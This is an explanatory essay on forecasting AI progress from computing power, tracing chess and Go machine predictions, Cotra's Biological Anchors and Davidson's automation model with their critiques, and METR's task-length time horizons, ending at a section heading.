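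Hsu and colleagues built Deep Thought as graduate students at Carnegie Mellon University. In 1988 it became the first machine to beat a grandmaster in a major tournament, ten months after Kasparov had said that no computer would do so before 2000. It searched 750,000 positions a second and played at a rating of about 2600. Some of the team then moved to IBM to build a machine that would search a billion positions a second.

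Their forecast is easy to reproduce. A billion is about 1,300 times 750,000, and each extra ply takes six times as much computation, so the new machine could search four plies deeper (6⁴ is 1,296). They used 200 rating points per ply, which gave a gain of 800 points and a rating of 3400. They put this at 500 points above Kasparov's record, which makes the record about 2900 on their scale (American ratings run higher than international ones). They thought the machine could beat Kasparov "perhaps as soon as 1992".

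The dating formula gives a second forecast from the same data. To match 2900, Deep Thought needed 300 more points, or 1.5 plies, which takes a speed about 15 times higher, 11 million positions a second. The rival machine Hitech had searched 120,000 a second in 1985 and Deep Thought 750,000 in 1988, a growth factor of 1.84 a year. At that rate, machines would close the gap in

ln(15) / ln(1.84) = 4.4 years,

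or around the start of 1993.

People doubted the 3400 figure at the time. Alliot (1990), in *Feng's (Deep Thought) article in Scientific American (long)*, relayed a French commentator's complaint that a player rated 3400 would destroy Kasparov, not just challenge him. Hsu replied that the number came from "simple minded extrapolation". Kasparov conceded that such a machine might beat most grandmasters, but not him or Karpov.

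### Deep Blue

IBM's machine, by then called Deep Blue, lost a match to Kasparov in 1996 and won the rematch in May 1997 by 3½ to 2½. The 1997 win was the first time a computer had beaten a reigning world champion in a match. Deep Blue used 480 special-purpose chips and searched about 200 million positions a second.

| Forecaster | Made | Event | Due | Happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell | 1957 | computer becomes world champion | by 1967 | 1997 |
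| McCarthy and Michie | 1968 | program beats Levy | by 1978 | 1989 |
| Hsu and colleagues | 1990 | machine beats Kasparov | "perhaps as soon as 1992" | 1997 |
| Kurzweil | 1990 | computer becomes world champion | 2000 | 1997 |

The forecasts based on speed did much better than the earlier ones, but they were also easier to make, because by 1990 machines were already beating grandmasters. At that stage, forecasts based on judgement alone did about as well. For example, in Compute! (1990), Jim Adams of the Association for Computing Machinery predicted a computer champion within four years.

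The trend in speed held almost perfectly. At a growth factor of 1.84 a year, machines should have reached 200 million positions a second in late 1997, a few months after Deep Blue did. The error was in the threshold, since Deep Blue was 18 times faster than the 11 million positions a second that the extrapolation called for. According to the rule of 200 points per ply, Deep Blue should have played at over 3200 and taken about five of the six points. Its actual score is what the Elo formula predicts for a lead of only 60 points. Six games are too few to measure a rating, but the result fits Thompson's finding that gains shrink as ratings rise. Because speed was growing so quickly, the error in the threshold shifted the predicted date by less than five years.

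The team also had to add chess knowledge. In the Los Angeles Times (1989), Murray Campbell, one of Deep Thought's builders, called speed "an easy way to make progress" and said that adding knowledge was harder. Hsu's *Designing a Single Chip Chess Grandmaster While Knowing Nothing About Chess* describes Deep Thought as a grandmaster in tournaments but not in matches, where strong opponents had time to learn its weaknesses and would "drive a truck thru the gaping holes". For Deep Blue, the team made chip speed secondary and tried to build every evaluation rule from the chess books into the hardware.

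The true threshold is hard to pin down because better chess knowledge lowers the speed a machine needs. Berliner (1990), Hitech's creator, reported that its rating had risen from 2150 to 2413 since 1985 with no increase in speed. At 200 points per ply, a tenfold increase in speed would have brought the same gain. A contributor to a newsgroup discussion with Uski recalls that Berliner also tested LoTech, a copy of Hitech with most of its chess knowledge removed, and that the two programs gained strength from speed at very different rates. Hsu (1999), in *IBM's deep blue chess grandmaster chips*, thought that a redesigned chip searching 30 million positions a second might let a desktop computer beat the champion. If so, the 1990 threshold was only about three times too low for a machine that knew as much chess as Deep Blue.

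Over a longer period, the rule of thumb works surprisingly well. In *Robot*, Moravec (1998) reports that computer chess ratings rose from 800 in 1956 to over 2700 in 1997, while the number of move sequences that machines could explore grew ten-millionfold. That increase is enough to search about nine plies deeper, so ratings rose roughly 210 points per ply. But this calculation attributes the whole gain to speed, when some of it came from four decades of better programming.

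### Why Go looked so far away

Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto (2014) give two reasons in IEEE Spectrum why the approach that worked for chess failed for Go. A Go player may have more than 250 moves to choose from, compared with about 40 in chess, and a game lasts about 350 moves, compared with about 50.

At its best, alpha-beta pruning reduces the effective number of moves searched at each ply to its square root, about 6 for chess and 16 for Go. Searching 12 plies ahead therefore takes about 2 billion positions in chess and 240 trillion in Go, over 100,000 times as many, which requires about 17 doublings of computing speed. If speed doubled every two years from 1997, a Go machine would match Deep Blue's search depth in about 2031.

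Even that date assumes that searching deeper would help as much in Go as it did in chess. The benefit depends on how well the program can score the final positions. A chess program can do this fairly well by counting pieces. In Go all stones are alike, and their value depends on which groups will survive, which is often settled only a hundred moves later. A machine that searched deeply but scored badly could still choose poor moves, just as a drug company that screens millions of compounds with a poor laboratory test could still choose poor drugs.

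Hsu, who was more optimistic than most, predicted in IEEE Spectrum in 2007 that brute force of the kind used in Deep Blue could produce a champion-level Go machine within ten years. *Cracking Go*, a Slashdot post by prostoalex, quotes Hsu's "gut feeling" that searching a trillion positions a second, 5,000 times Deep Blue's speed, would be enough. A champion-level machine did arrive within ten years, but it worked quite differently.

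### Random games, then neural networks

Around 2005 and 2006, researchers found a way to score Go positions using only the rules of the game. In Monte Carlo tree search, the program picks a position to examine and plays random legal moves for both sides until the game ends. It records who won, updates the winning rate of every position in the tree that led to that game, adds a new position to the tree and starts again. If random games that follow move A end in a win 73% of the time and those that follow move B only 54%, move A is probably better. The program spends most of its time on promising moves but keeps trying neglected ones, in case their early results were unlucky. When time runs out, it usually plays the move with the most wins, since 65,000 wins in 100,000 games is more reliable evidence than 7 in 10.

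Go programs improved quickly. In 2009 Fuego, developed at Schaeffer and colleagues' university, beat the professional Chou Chun-hsun on a small 9-by-9 board. On the full 19-by-19 board, Crazy Stone beat a top professional after being given a four-stone head start, which put it at about the level of a very strong amateur. By 2014 progress had slowed. Schaeffer and colleagues still expected programs to match the best humans "eventually", but gave no date.

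The other change was to add neural networks, programs that learn from examples. AlphaGo, built by Google's DeepMind, had a policy network that suggested good moves and a value network that estimated who was winning. DeepMind trained them on human games from an internet server and then on games that AlphaGo played against itself. The value network could score a position, which the chess method required and which had kept it from working in Go. AlphaGo combined the networks with Monte Carlo search and beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1.

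### What forecasters had expected

Google's announcement, *AlphaGo* (2016), says experts had predicted that a computer would need at least another ten years to beat an elite professional. One of them was Rémi Coulom, who designed the Go program Crazy Stone. In *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (2016), Brundage objects that nobody had surveyed experts properly and that others were less pessimistic. The AI researcher Michael Bowling told him about a year before the Lee Sedol match that it would take five years at most.

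In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita extended the trend in the best Go programs' ranks and predicted superhuman play in four years, which was one year too early. He extrapolated playing strength itself, so he didn't need a theory of how computing power turns into skill.

The experts' estimate of ten years may have been reasonable for the kind of program they knew. Brundage could find no earlier Go program that used more than about 36 ordinary processors. AlphaGo's largest version used 1,920, along with 280 graphics processors (GPUs), chips that are good at running neural networks. If chip speed doubled every two years, it would take more than 11 years to match that 53-fold increase in processors. Google got there sooner by spending more, which can't be predicted from chip speed alone. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022), a study of chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding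 and oil exploration, finds that designers in these fields also paid to increase computing power faster than hardware was improving.

### Dividing the credit between hardware and software

*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) examines how much algorithmic improvements contributed to progress in six areas of computing, including chess and Go. Gains from algorithms were roughly 50 to 100% as large as gains from hardware, and they mostly came in small steps that formed a fairly smooth curve over the years. If both gains are counted in doublings and hardware speed doubles every 24 months, results improve as much as they would from hardware alone if its speed doubled every 12 to 16 months. A forecaster who counts only hardware will therefore predict dates that are too late, which is why forecasts for language models now try to count both.

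Researchers can directly test the split between hardware and software gains in chess because old programs still run. Michael Hippke estimated in 2020 that Stockfish, a modern chess program, would play at Kasparov's level on a desktop PC from 1994. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* describes the opposite test, which runs the 1990s program Rebel 6 on a modern machine.

Tests on old and new computers can give different estimates of software progress. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, AI researcher Paul Christiano explains that this happens because programmers tune each program for the machines of its time. Suppose a new program can beat an old one on the old computer with only 1% of the computing power, while on the new computer the old program might need 10,000 times the power to keep up. Software progress would then be worth a factor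 of 100 on the old computer and 10,000 on the new one. Some of the apparent improvement in software therefore depends on having bigger computers.

The strength gained from added computing speed also changes as methods change. According to a forum reply (jack512, *Computer Chess Strength*), searching one ply deeper adds about 50 rating points in modern programs, a quarter of what it added in the 1970s. Modern programs skip more lines, so each extra ply takes much less computing but also adds less strength.

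### Was computing power the wrong metric for Go?

There is a fairly strong case that search speed was a misleading metric for Go. Positions searched per second had worked as a metric for chess, but AlphaGo examined thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had. Brundage notes that AlphaGo's networks beat every earlier program even without tree search. Facebook's much smaller team had also used neural networks to improve its program by two or three amateur ranks in a few months. People who looked at the size of the game tree in 1997 would have predicted a date for Go about 15 years too late.

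But the new methods needed a great deal of computing power. With 48 ordinary processors and one GPU, AlphaGo was rated around 2200, only slightly above its rivals. The version with 280 GPUs was rated well over 3000. The number of GPUs had doubled a little more than eight times and the rating had risen by at least 800 points, so AlphaGo gained about 100 points per doubling, the same as the old rule for chess machines. Brundage doubts that the same algorithms could have produced a superhuman player 10 or 20 years earlier. The day before the Lee Sedol match, Brundage also extended the trend to the match's longer thinking time and found that this alone might bring AlphaGo to about Lee's level. The match result fits this estimate, but it doesn't isolate the effect of thinking time, because DeepMind had also improved the program in the meantime.

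Training took even more computing power. Carey's *Interpreting AI compute trends* (2018) reports that AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 successor that learned without any human games, used 300,000 times as much as AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. OpenAI's *AI and efficiency* estimates that, with better methods, AlphaZero reached the same level a year later using an eighth of the computing power.

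Computing power probably determined roughly when strong Go programs became possible, but a forecaster counting positions per second in 2005 had no way to know how much of it a neural network would need to learn the game. The relationship between computing power and playing strength could be measured only after somebody had built a working program, and from then on it was as regular as in chess. Yamashita's trend in playing strength avoided this problem but was not reliable either. Brundage thinks that repeating the calculation around 2015, after progress had slowed, would probably have given a later date.

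## AI timelines from computing power

Engineers could plot a chess machine's strength against its speed because they had working machines to measure. Nobody has yet built an AI that can do everything people can, so forecasters cannot measure how much computing power one would need. To predict when one will arrive, most have estimated that amount from the human brain.

### Matching the brain's speed

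In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that a humanlike computer would need to perform 10 trillion operations a second. If hardware kept improving at the same rate, a $10 million supercomputer would reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. Hardware improved faster than that. In 2017 a $700 graphics card could do about 11 trillion simple calculations a second, but no one had built a humanlike machine.

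People disagree about whether Moravec's forecast failed. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, has an imaginary Moravec project strong AI "in 2010 or thereabouts". But Moravec titled the relevant part of his book "Human equivalence in 40 years", which points to 2028. That date is still ahead and looks much less far-fetched than it did ten years ago.

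Ray Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs up to 10¹⁶ calculations a second and predicted human-level AI in 2029. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) explains the theory behind his dates. His theory extends the envelope curve that forecasters drew for vehicle speed to everything, with each new technology improving faster than the last. Kurzweil's curve runs from the Big Bang to the mid-2040s, when he expects human and machine intelligence to merge. The historian Henry Adams tried something similar in the 1900s, starting from the growth of coal mining, and concluded that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

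Moravec and Kurzweil estimated the computing speed needed to run a mind. But a fast computer also needs the right program, and in modern AI the program comes from training, which takes far more computation than running the trained model. A forecast based on training compute therefore needs a different threshold from theirs.

### Biological Anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, which funded work on AI risk, tried to estimate that threshold. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra 2020) estimates when someone could afford to train a "transformative model", a single model whose many copies would together amount to transformative AI. The forecast depends on how much compute the training would take with the methods of 2020 and when a project could pay for it.

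For most of the anchors, Cotra used the formula

training FLOP = F × H × N

F is the computation the model does per "subjective second", the time it takes to process as much data as a person takes in during one second. Cotra put the brain at about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second and allowed the model ten times as much, because AI designs were still cruder than brains. H is the effective horizon, roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change made the model better or worse. N is the number of such stretches the model needs, which grows with the number of parameters, the adjustable values in a neural network. A network of this size would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses.

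The horizon length, H, was the biggest source of uncertainty. A model learning to predict the next word gets feedback within a second, while one learning to master new skills over months may need years of experience for each lesson. A long task does not always need a long horizon, though. A game of Dota, a team combat game, lasts about 20 minutes, but OpenAI's program learned to beat people with a horizon of about two minutes. Cotra therefore split this approach into three anchors with short, medium and long horizons. With a typical short horizon of 32 seconds, each lesson takes about 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the median of 10³¹ FLOP is enough for about 30 trillion lessons.

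| Anchor | Where the threshold comes from | Median FLOP with 2020 methods | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | one brain's computation from birth to age 32, adjusted upward | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | brain-sized network, lessons of about 32 seconds | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | brain's speed, but only as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | brain-sized network, lessons of about 9 hours | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
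| Long horizon | brain-sized network, lessons of about a year | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | every animal brain since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | more than any anchor implies | not estimated | 10% |

The lifetime anchor starts from 10¹⁵ FLOP a second for a billion seconds, or 10²⁴ FLOP. That was about ten times the computation DeepMind used to train AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft. Cotra multiplied it by 1,000 because AI systems learn much less from each example than people do. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 was trained on about 100 human lifetimes' worth of text, and AlphaStar on 10,000 lifetimes of play. Cotra also ruled out any threshold below AlphaStar's level and discounted those up to 10²⁷, since a company would probably have trained a transformative model already if so little computation were enough. This raised the median to 10²⁸ FLOP.

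The genome anchor is based on the fact that evolution searched through genomes, recipes for brains that hold only about 750 million bytes, rather than through possible brains directly. If engineers could search through similarly compact recipes, they would need far less training data. Cotra doubted that they could do this soon, because such a network would have over a million times fewer parameters than usual for its amount of computation.

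To estimate how much computation evolution used, Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ animals were alive at any time in the roughly 10¹⁶ seconds since the first neurons, each with the brain of a nematode worm doing 10,000 FLOP a second. The total is about 10⁴¹ FLOP. Cotra gave 90% odds that this much or less would be enough, partly because AlphaStar could do far more than a primitive jellyfish even though its whole training run used less computation than evolution did in one second. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* questions whether this is an upper limit, since anyone who repeated evolution on a computer would also have to simulate the animals' surroundings.

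### From a threshold to a date

Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*, a summary by a research group that tracks trends in AI, sets out the assumptions about how much computation will be affordable. Spending on the largest training run would rise quickly until 2025 and then double every two years, up to 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. The price of computation would halve every 2.5 years until it had fallen a millionfold. For most anchors, better algorithms would halve the required computation every two to three years, up to a total reduction of between 100-fold and 100,000-fold.

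After 2025, these rates multiply to growth of about 2.5 times a year (1.41 × 1.32 × 1.3). The best AI of 2020 used about 10²³ FLOP, and the medium-horizon anchor is almost twelve orders of magnitude higher. At 2.5 times a year, the dating formula gives 30 years for twelve orders of magnitude, which puts the date at 2050. The full calculation, with its probability distributions and ceilings, gave a median of 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050. It also gave about an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030 and a 78% chance before 2100.

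### Three objections

Yudkowsky argued that the amount of computation a brain uses is a poor guide to how much an AI needs. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would forecast that AI will arrive when a computer can run on 20 watts. Two systems that do a job in different ways need not use the same amount of any resource. Yudkowsky also expected new methods to make the calculation irrelevant. If existing methods would produce AI only in the 2050s, researchers would look for better ones and probably find them before then.

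The usual reply is that comparisons with nature have worked tolerably well elsewhere, as in Kokotajlo's comparison of engines with bird muscle. Paul Christiano, who advised on Biological Anchors, compared human technologies with their natural counterparts. According to Cotra, he found that the technologies typically cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to make and used 10 to 1,000 times as much energy. These ranges are wide but narrower than the spread between the anchors. A researcher who answered Yudkowsky's later post *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025) called the method the worst way to predict AI timelines "except all those other approaches" that people have tried, but conceded that the evidence for comparing nature with technology was very thin, consisting mainly of an eight-page document.

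The blogger Nostalgebraist objected that Cotra's elaborate model depended on a few guesses, above all that computing would keep getting cheaper. The guess about algorithms rested mainly on one paper about image recognition, and Cotra had said that it got the least research time of the four main inputs. Tests with other people's inputs support the objection. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?* compares Cotra's inputs with those of forecasters in a tournament and finds that much of the difference in dates comes from how fast each side expects computing to get cheaper. Most of the effort had gone into the threshold, as *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* points out, and the resulting distribution still spanned more than 20 orders of magnitude.

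Holden Karnofsky, who then led Open Philanthropy, thought that Yudkowsky was attacking claims the report did not make. The report dates one brute-force route, training a single huge model with familiar methods. If someone finds a cheaper route, AI will arrive earlier, so the method limits how late AI is likely to arrive but does not give an exact date. Epoch AI similarly calls the result a "soft upper bound". In Cold Takes' *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky still found it the most informative forecast available, with caveats.

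Reading the 2050 median as a soft upper bound is a fair defence of the method, but it makes the forecast hard to score. If AI arrives in 2032, the bound will have been correct but not very useful. People also read the median as an estimate. In the 2025 discussion, the researcher who defended the method agreed that a median of about 30 years was a reasonable summary of Open Philanthropy's view around 2020.

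### Growth much faster than forecast

By 2026 Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, thought a median in the 2050s was no longer plausible. His post *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) attributes the error mainly to one input. Cotra and Tom Davidson, whose 2023 model built on hers, had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Growth of twelve orders of magnitude takes 22 years at the first rate and 12 years at the second.

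Alexander took these figures from John Crox's report card on Davidson's model, but Crox's *Takeoff speeds update* (2025) gives slightly different ones, with about 12-fold growth against an expected 2.5-fold. The 2.5 figure is closer than 3.6 to Cotra's assumptions for the years after 2025. It also fits the published median better, since 3.6-fold growth would have closed a gap of twelve orders of magnitude in 2042.

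The two accounts also attribute the error to different causes. Astral Codex Ten says the main cause was algorithmic progress, which made training three times as efficient each year instead of the expected 1.3 times. Spending and chip prices were close to the forecast, though neither forecaster had allowed for longer training runs. Davidson's model also underestimated growth in physical compute. The settings Crox lists imply growth of about 1.9-fold a year, compared with a measured four- to fivefold. By that count, the model's annual growth rates for physical compute and algorithms were each too low by a factor of about 2.3, so the two errors mattered about equally.

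Cotra based the algorithm figure on a study by Hernandez and Brown, which found that the compute needed to match a 2012 image-recognition network fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving every 16 months. Cotra assumed a longer halving time of two to three years because researchers can improve a narrow benchmark more easily than a general ability. Without that adjustment, effective compute would have grown about 3.1-fold a year and closed the gap in 24 years instead of 30. The adjustment therefore explains about a third of the error. Most of the rest came from using old image networks to represent frontier AI. Astral Codex Ten notes that measured algorithmic progress can vary tenfold depending on the task, and that researchers had already found most of the easy improvements for image recognition.

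The next table applies both growth rates in Crox's report card to Cotra's medians, starting from 10²³ FLOP in 2020. It leaves out Cotra's ceilings and keeps both growth rates constant.

| Anchor | Year reached at 2.5-fold growth | Year reached at 12-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 2033 | 2025 |
| Short horizon | 2040 | 2027 |
| Genome | 2046 | 2030 |
| Medium horizon | 2049 | 2031 |
| Long horizon | 2058 | 2034 |
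| Evolution | 2065 | 2037 |

Faster growth brings every date forward and narrows the range of dates. The thresholds differ by a factor of 10 trillion, but at the measured growth rate they would be reached only twelve years apart.

AI has probably passed the lifetime anchor, which Cotra had given a weight of only 5%. Crox estimates that OpenAI's o1, one of the best models of late 2024, would have taken about 10²⁷ FLOP to train with 2022 algorithms. With 2020 algorithms it would have taken about 10²⁸, if algorithms improved threefold a year. The model did not change the economy on anything like the scale of the Industrial Revolution, which is evidence against this anchor.

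Nobody expects 12-fold growth to last until 2037. Crox thinks that continuing at this pace past 2030 would require a leading company to spend close to a trillion dollars on training and serving its models, and that investors would fund this only if AI looked very close to human level. If growth slows, the anchors will again give arrival dates decades apart.

### Davidson's model, rerun

In Cotra's model, AI arrives once a threshold is met, while in Davidson's, published by Open Philanthropy in 2023, AI takes over work gradually and speeds up AI research as it does so. AI that does a tenth of AI researchers' work speeds up progress somewhat, which brings the next tenth sooner. The main new input is the gap in effective compute between AI that could do a small share of tasks and AI that could do them all. Davidson's best guess was that going from 1% to 20% of tasks, weighted by economic value,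 would take two orders of magnitude more effective compute, and going from 20% to 100% would take another four.

The original model predicted full automation in about 2040. Its threshold, 10³⁶ FLOP with 2022 algorithms, came from roughly the middle of Cotra's range. Astral Codex Ten says that Crox's rerun with measured growth gives 2030, but this description leaves out half of what Crox changed.

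| Change to Davidson's model | Date of full automation |
|---|---|
| None | about 2040 |
| Measured growth only | late 2034 |
| Lower threshold only | 2032 |
| Both | late 2028 |

Crox's overall estimate of 2030 is an average over several scenarios that run from 2026 to 2035. With measured growth alone, the model's date is still four years later.

Crox based the lower threshold mainly on a judgement about current AI rather than on comparisons with the brain. He judged that the best systems of 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks and put their effective compute at about 10²⁷ FLOP. Applying Davidson's gap of six orders of magnitude between 1% and 100% automation gives 2 × 10³² FLOP for full automation, 5,000 times lower than the earlier figure.

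That is an improvement in one respect, because the best evidence about what AI needs probably comes from AI. But Crox admits that the 2.5% share is hard to ground in data. He cites tests in which AI matched people given a few hours for a task, and researchers' willingness to pay for AI tools. He also warns that a true share of 0.25% or 15% would substantially change the forecast. In his aggressive scenario, with 10% automation in 2024 and a smaller gap, AI automates every task by the end of 2026, which has not happened.

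In the RAND review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) say that compute-based models currently give estimates near 2030. They add that modest changes to the biological inputs can move the date by decades, and that nobody has systematically replicated Cotra's or Davidson's model.

### One bad input, or a missing threshold?

Alexander concludes that one badly estimated input spoiled a sound method. Progress since 2020 came mostly from building larger data centres, and the effect of compute stayed smooth and measurable. He also argues that the anchors did little harm because the high and low ones cancel out. Cotra's table supports this, since the weighted average of its exponents, leaving out "none of these", is 34.6, almost exactly the medium-horizon anchor by itself.

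Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, thought that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra assumed, and that the model was overconfident because it used single numbers for how fast algorithms and prices would change. In 2022 Hobbhahn suggested using ranges instead, which would have shown how much the forecast depended on these rates and raised the odds of an early date. Astral Codex Ten quotes the suggestion with approval.

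Critics reply that extrapolating compute was easy but estimating how much AI would need was hard, and that question has remained unsettled since 2020. On this view, the average of the anchors is no better than the anchors themselves, even though the one based on worms and the one based on childhood err in opposite directions.

The critics also point out that the same model can give very different dates. Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the AI Futures Model, recalls replacing each input in Cotra's spreadsheet with his own best guess at the time and getting a median of about 2030. A critic argued that if one careful user gets 2030 from the spreadsheet and another gets 2050, they should admit that the intuition comes first. Kokotajlo answered that working through the model had changed his intuitions, not the other way round, though he agreed that intuition still plays a central role.

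The critics are right about the threshold. The evidence since 2020 tests Cotra's growth rates and supports the choice of compute as the metric, but it can rule out only thresholds that AI has already passed. Alexander argues that it also rules out the "seconds" anchor as too low, because AI can now do tasks that take people hours and is not yet transformative. But his argument confuses two kinds of horizon. Cotra's is the length of each training task, while Alexander's is the length of the tasks a trained model can complete. Models trained largely to predict the next word can now do tasks that take people hours, which if anything favours the "seconds" anchor.

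Kokotajlo's result is better evidence for the method than its critics acknowledge. He got a date close to current estimates by correcting inputs that people could research, and the spreadsheet let others see where he and Cotra disagreed. Yudkowsky was right that AI would probably come before 2050, but he offered few checkable numbers. His reason, that a new paradigm would arrive, has not held up so far. According to Astral Codex Ten, no new paradigm has replaced training ever larger networks since 2020.

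### What "effective compute" takes in

Whether that last judgement is right depends on how one counts changes since 2020 besides the growth of the networks. Developers have used better training data and reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. Models also use more compute when answering. Starting with o1 in 2024, companies trained models to reason at length before they reply, which improves the answers without a larger training run.

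Critics of Biological Anchors think this third change is the kind of new method Yudkowsky predicted. Training compute rose about 100-fold from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and again from GPT-3 to GPT-4. One critic estimates that GPT-5, released in 2025, used at most about ten times as much as GPT-4, which would mean that much of its improvement came from elsewhere. Defenders answer that the gain was a one-off, since a model that reasons for long enough costs more than hiring a person. Astral Codex Ten accepts that progress sped up in 2024 but argues that the change is too small to matter on a scale of twelve orders of magnitude.

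Training compute also leaves out most of the computing a laboratory does. A comment on Crox's report card cites estimates that OpenAI spent $400 million on training GPT-4.5 and $7 billion on all its computing in 2024. Much of the rest went to experiments and answering users.

Effective compute accounts for other sources of improvement, such as cleaner data or longer reasoning, only by definition. Researchers measure algorithmic progress by how much less training compute a newer model needs to reach the same score, so anything else that raises the score counts as better algorithms. Crox knowingly counts data as algorithmic progress. He also suggests that, if reasoning models speed up progress, algorithmic progress may have gone from threefold a year to tenfold or more. Researchers can adjust the algorithmic multiplier to fit any surprise after it happens, so a good fit to past data is weak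 evidence that it will predict the next one.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three separate estimates of the multiplier, from Epoch AI, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and a study of model prices. All fall between about three- and fourfold a year, and their agreement is evidence that the multiplier measures something real. But the estimate depends on which models researchers compare. *Catch-up algorithmic progress* (2025) argues that the rate is as high as 60-fold a year for reaching a level that a leading model has already reached. One commenter objects that a few unusually wasteful models, such as Grok 3, account for most of that result.

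Multiplying growth in computing power by algorithmic progress wrongly treats the two as independent. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, researchers at the University of Chicago found that the largest algorithmic advances could not simply be scaled up from small experiments, because developing and testing them took a great deal of compute. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, does better than older designs at large scale but worse at small scale. Christiano made the same observation about chess programs tuned to the computers of their time. A slowdown in building data centres would therefore probably slow algorithmic progress too, and a forecast that extends each trend separately would not account for this.

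A better test is to state in advance what AI will be able to do at a given level of effective compute, as Crox did in 2025. In his central scenario, AI can automate at least 20% of AI research tasks by the end of 2026, 50% by the end of 2027 and all of them by the end of 2028. Anyone can check these predictions once people agree on how to count a share of research tasks.

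## AI timelines from the length of tasks completed

Nobody can count the share of research tasks that AI can do without first agreeing on what the tasks are. METR, a research non-profit that tests AI systems, avoids this problem by measuring an AI's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it can complete, based on how long a skilled person would need. Like a chess rating, the time horizon comes from tests of working systems, so its trend does not depend on guesses about the brain. But how long the horizon must be before AI can take over AI research, let alone transform the economy, is still a guess.

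### How METR computes a time horizon

METR introduced the metric in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) uses 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program scores each answer. METR hires professionals with about five years' experience to do the tasks as fast as they can. It takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length, so that one very slow attempt doesn't dominate. Each AI model attempts every task about six times.

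METR fits a logistic curve to each model's results. In the notation of Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, it is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

where p is the chance that the model succeeds on a task of length t, and α and β are fitted separately for each model. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the right-hand side is zero, which is 2^(α/β). The 80% horizon comes from the same curve and was about five times shorter in the 2025 paper. That ratio implies that the odds of success, p/(1 − p), fall by about 45% each time a task gets twice as long.

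The 80% horizon is not an independent measurement, because each model's curve has only two fitted numbers. METR (2026) points out that a model can get a lower 80% horizon by improving on the tasks it usually fails, because this flattens the fitted curve.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the AI works on them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that AI agents, which use tools and act in many steps, are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The AI has an even chance of success on average across two-hour tasks, but its chances vary from task to task. On METR's original tasks, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take a person 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest. The people METR times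 are new to the project, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new freelancer two hours and an employee who knew the project less time.

### A trend that got steeper

The table shows some of METR's estimates. The last row comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), which Cotra wrote after joining METR.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
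| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

From 2019 to 2025, the longest horizon doubled about every 196 days, with a confidence interval of 162 to 223. Among models released since 2023, it doubled every 131 days (107 to 161), and among those released since 2024, every 89 days. The rate depends somewhat on the tasks used, as METR's earlier set of 170 tasks gave 165 days instead of 131 for models released since 2023.

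METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 20 November and added much longer tasks. Citing the news site The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks of about a working week and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. This is roughly tenfold growth a year, compared with 3.6-fold at the original pace.

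Epoch AI tested whether the acceleration was real by fitting several curves to past data and checking how well each predicted data left out of the fit. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of its four metrics, including METR's horizon, and reasoning models appear to be the cause.

In March 2025 METR's researchers predicted that within five years AI would be able to automate many software tasks that take a person a month. A month is two doublings from a week, so at the November rate the prediction would come true in mid-2027, almost three years before that period ends.

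### Weaknesses in the measurement

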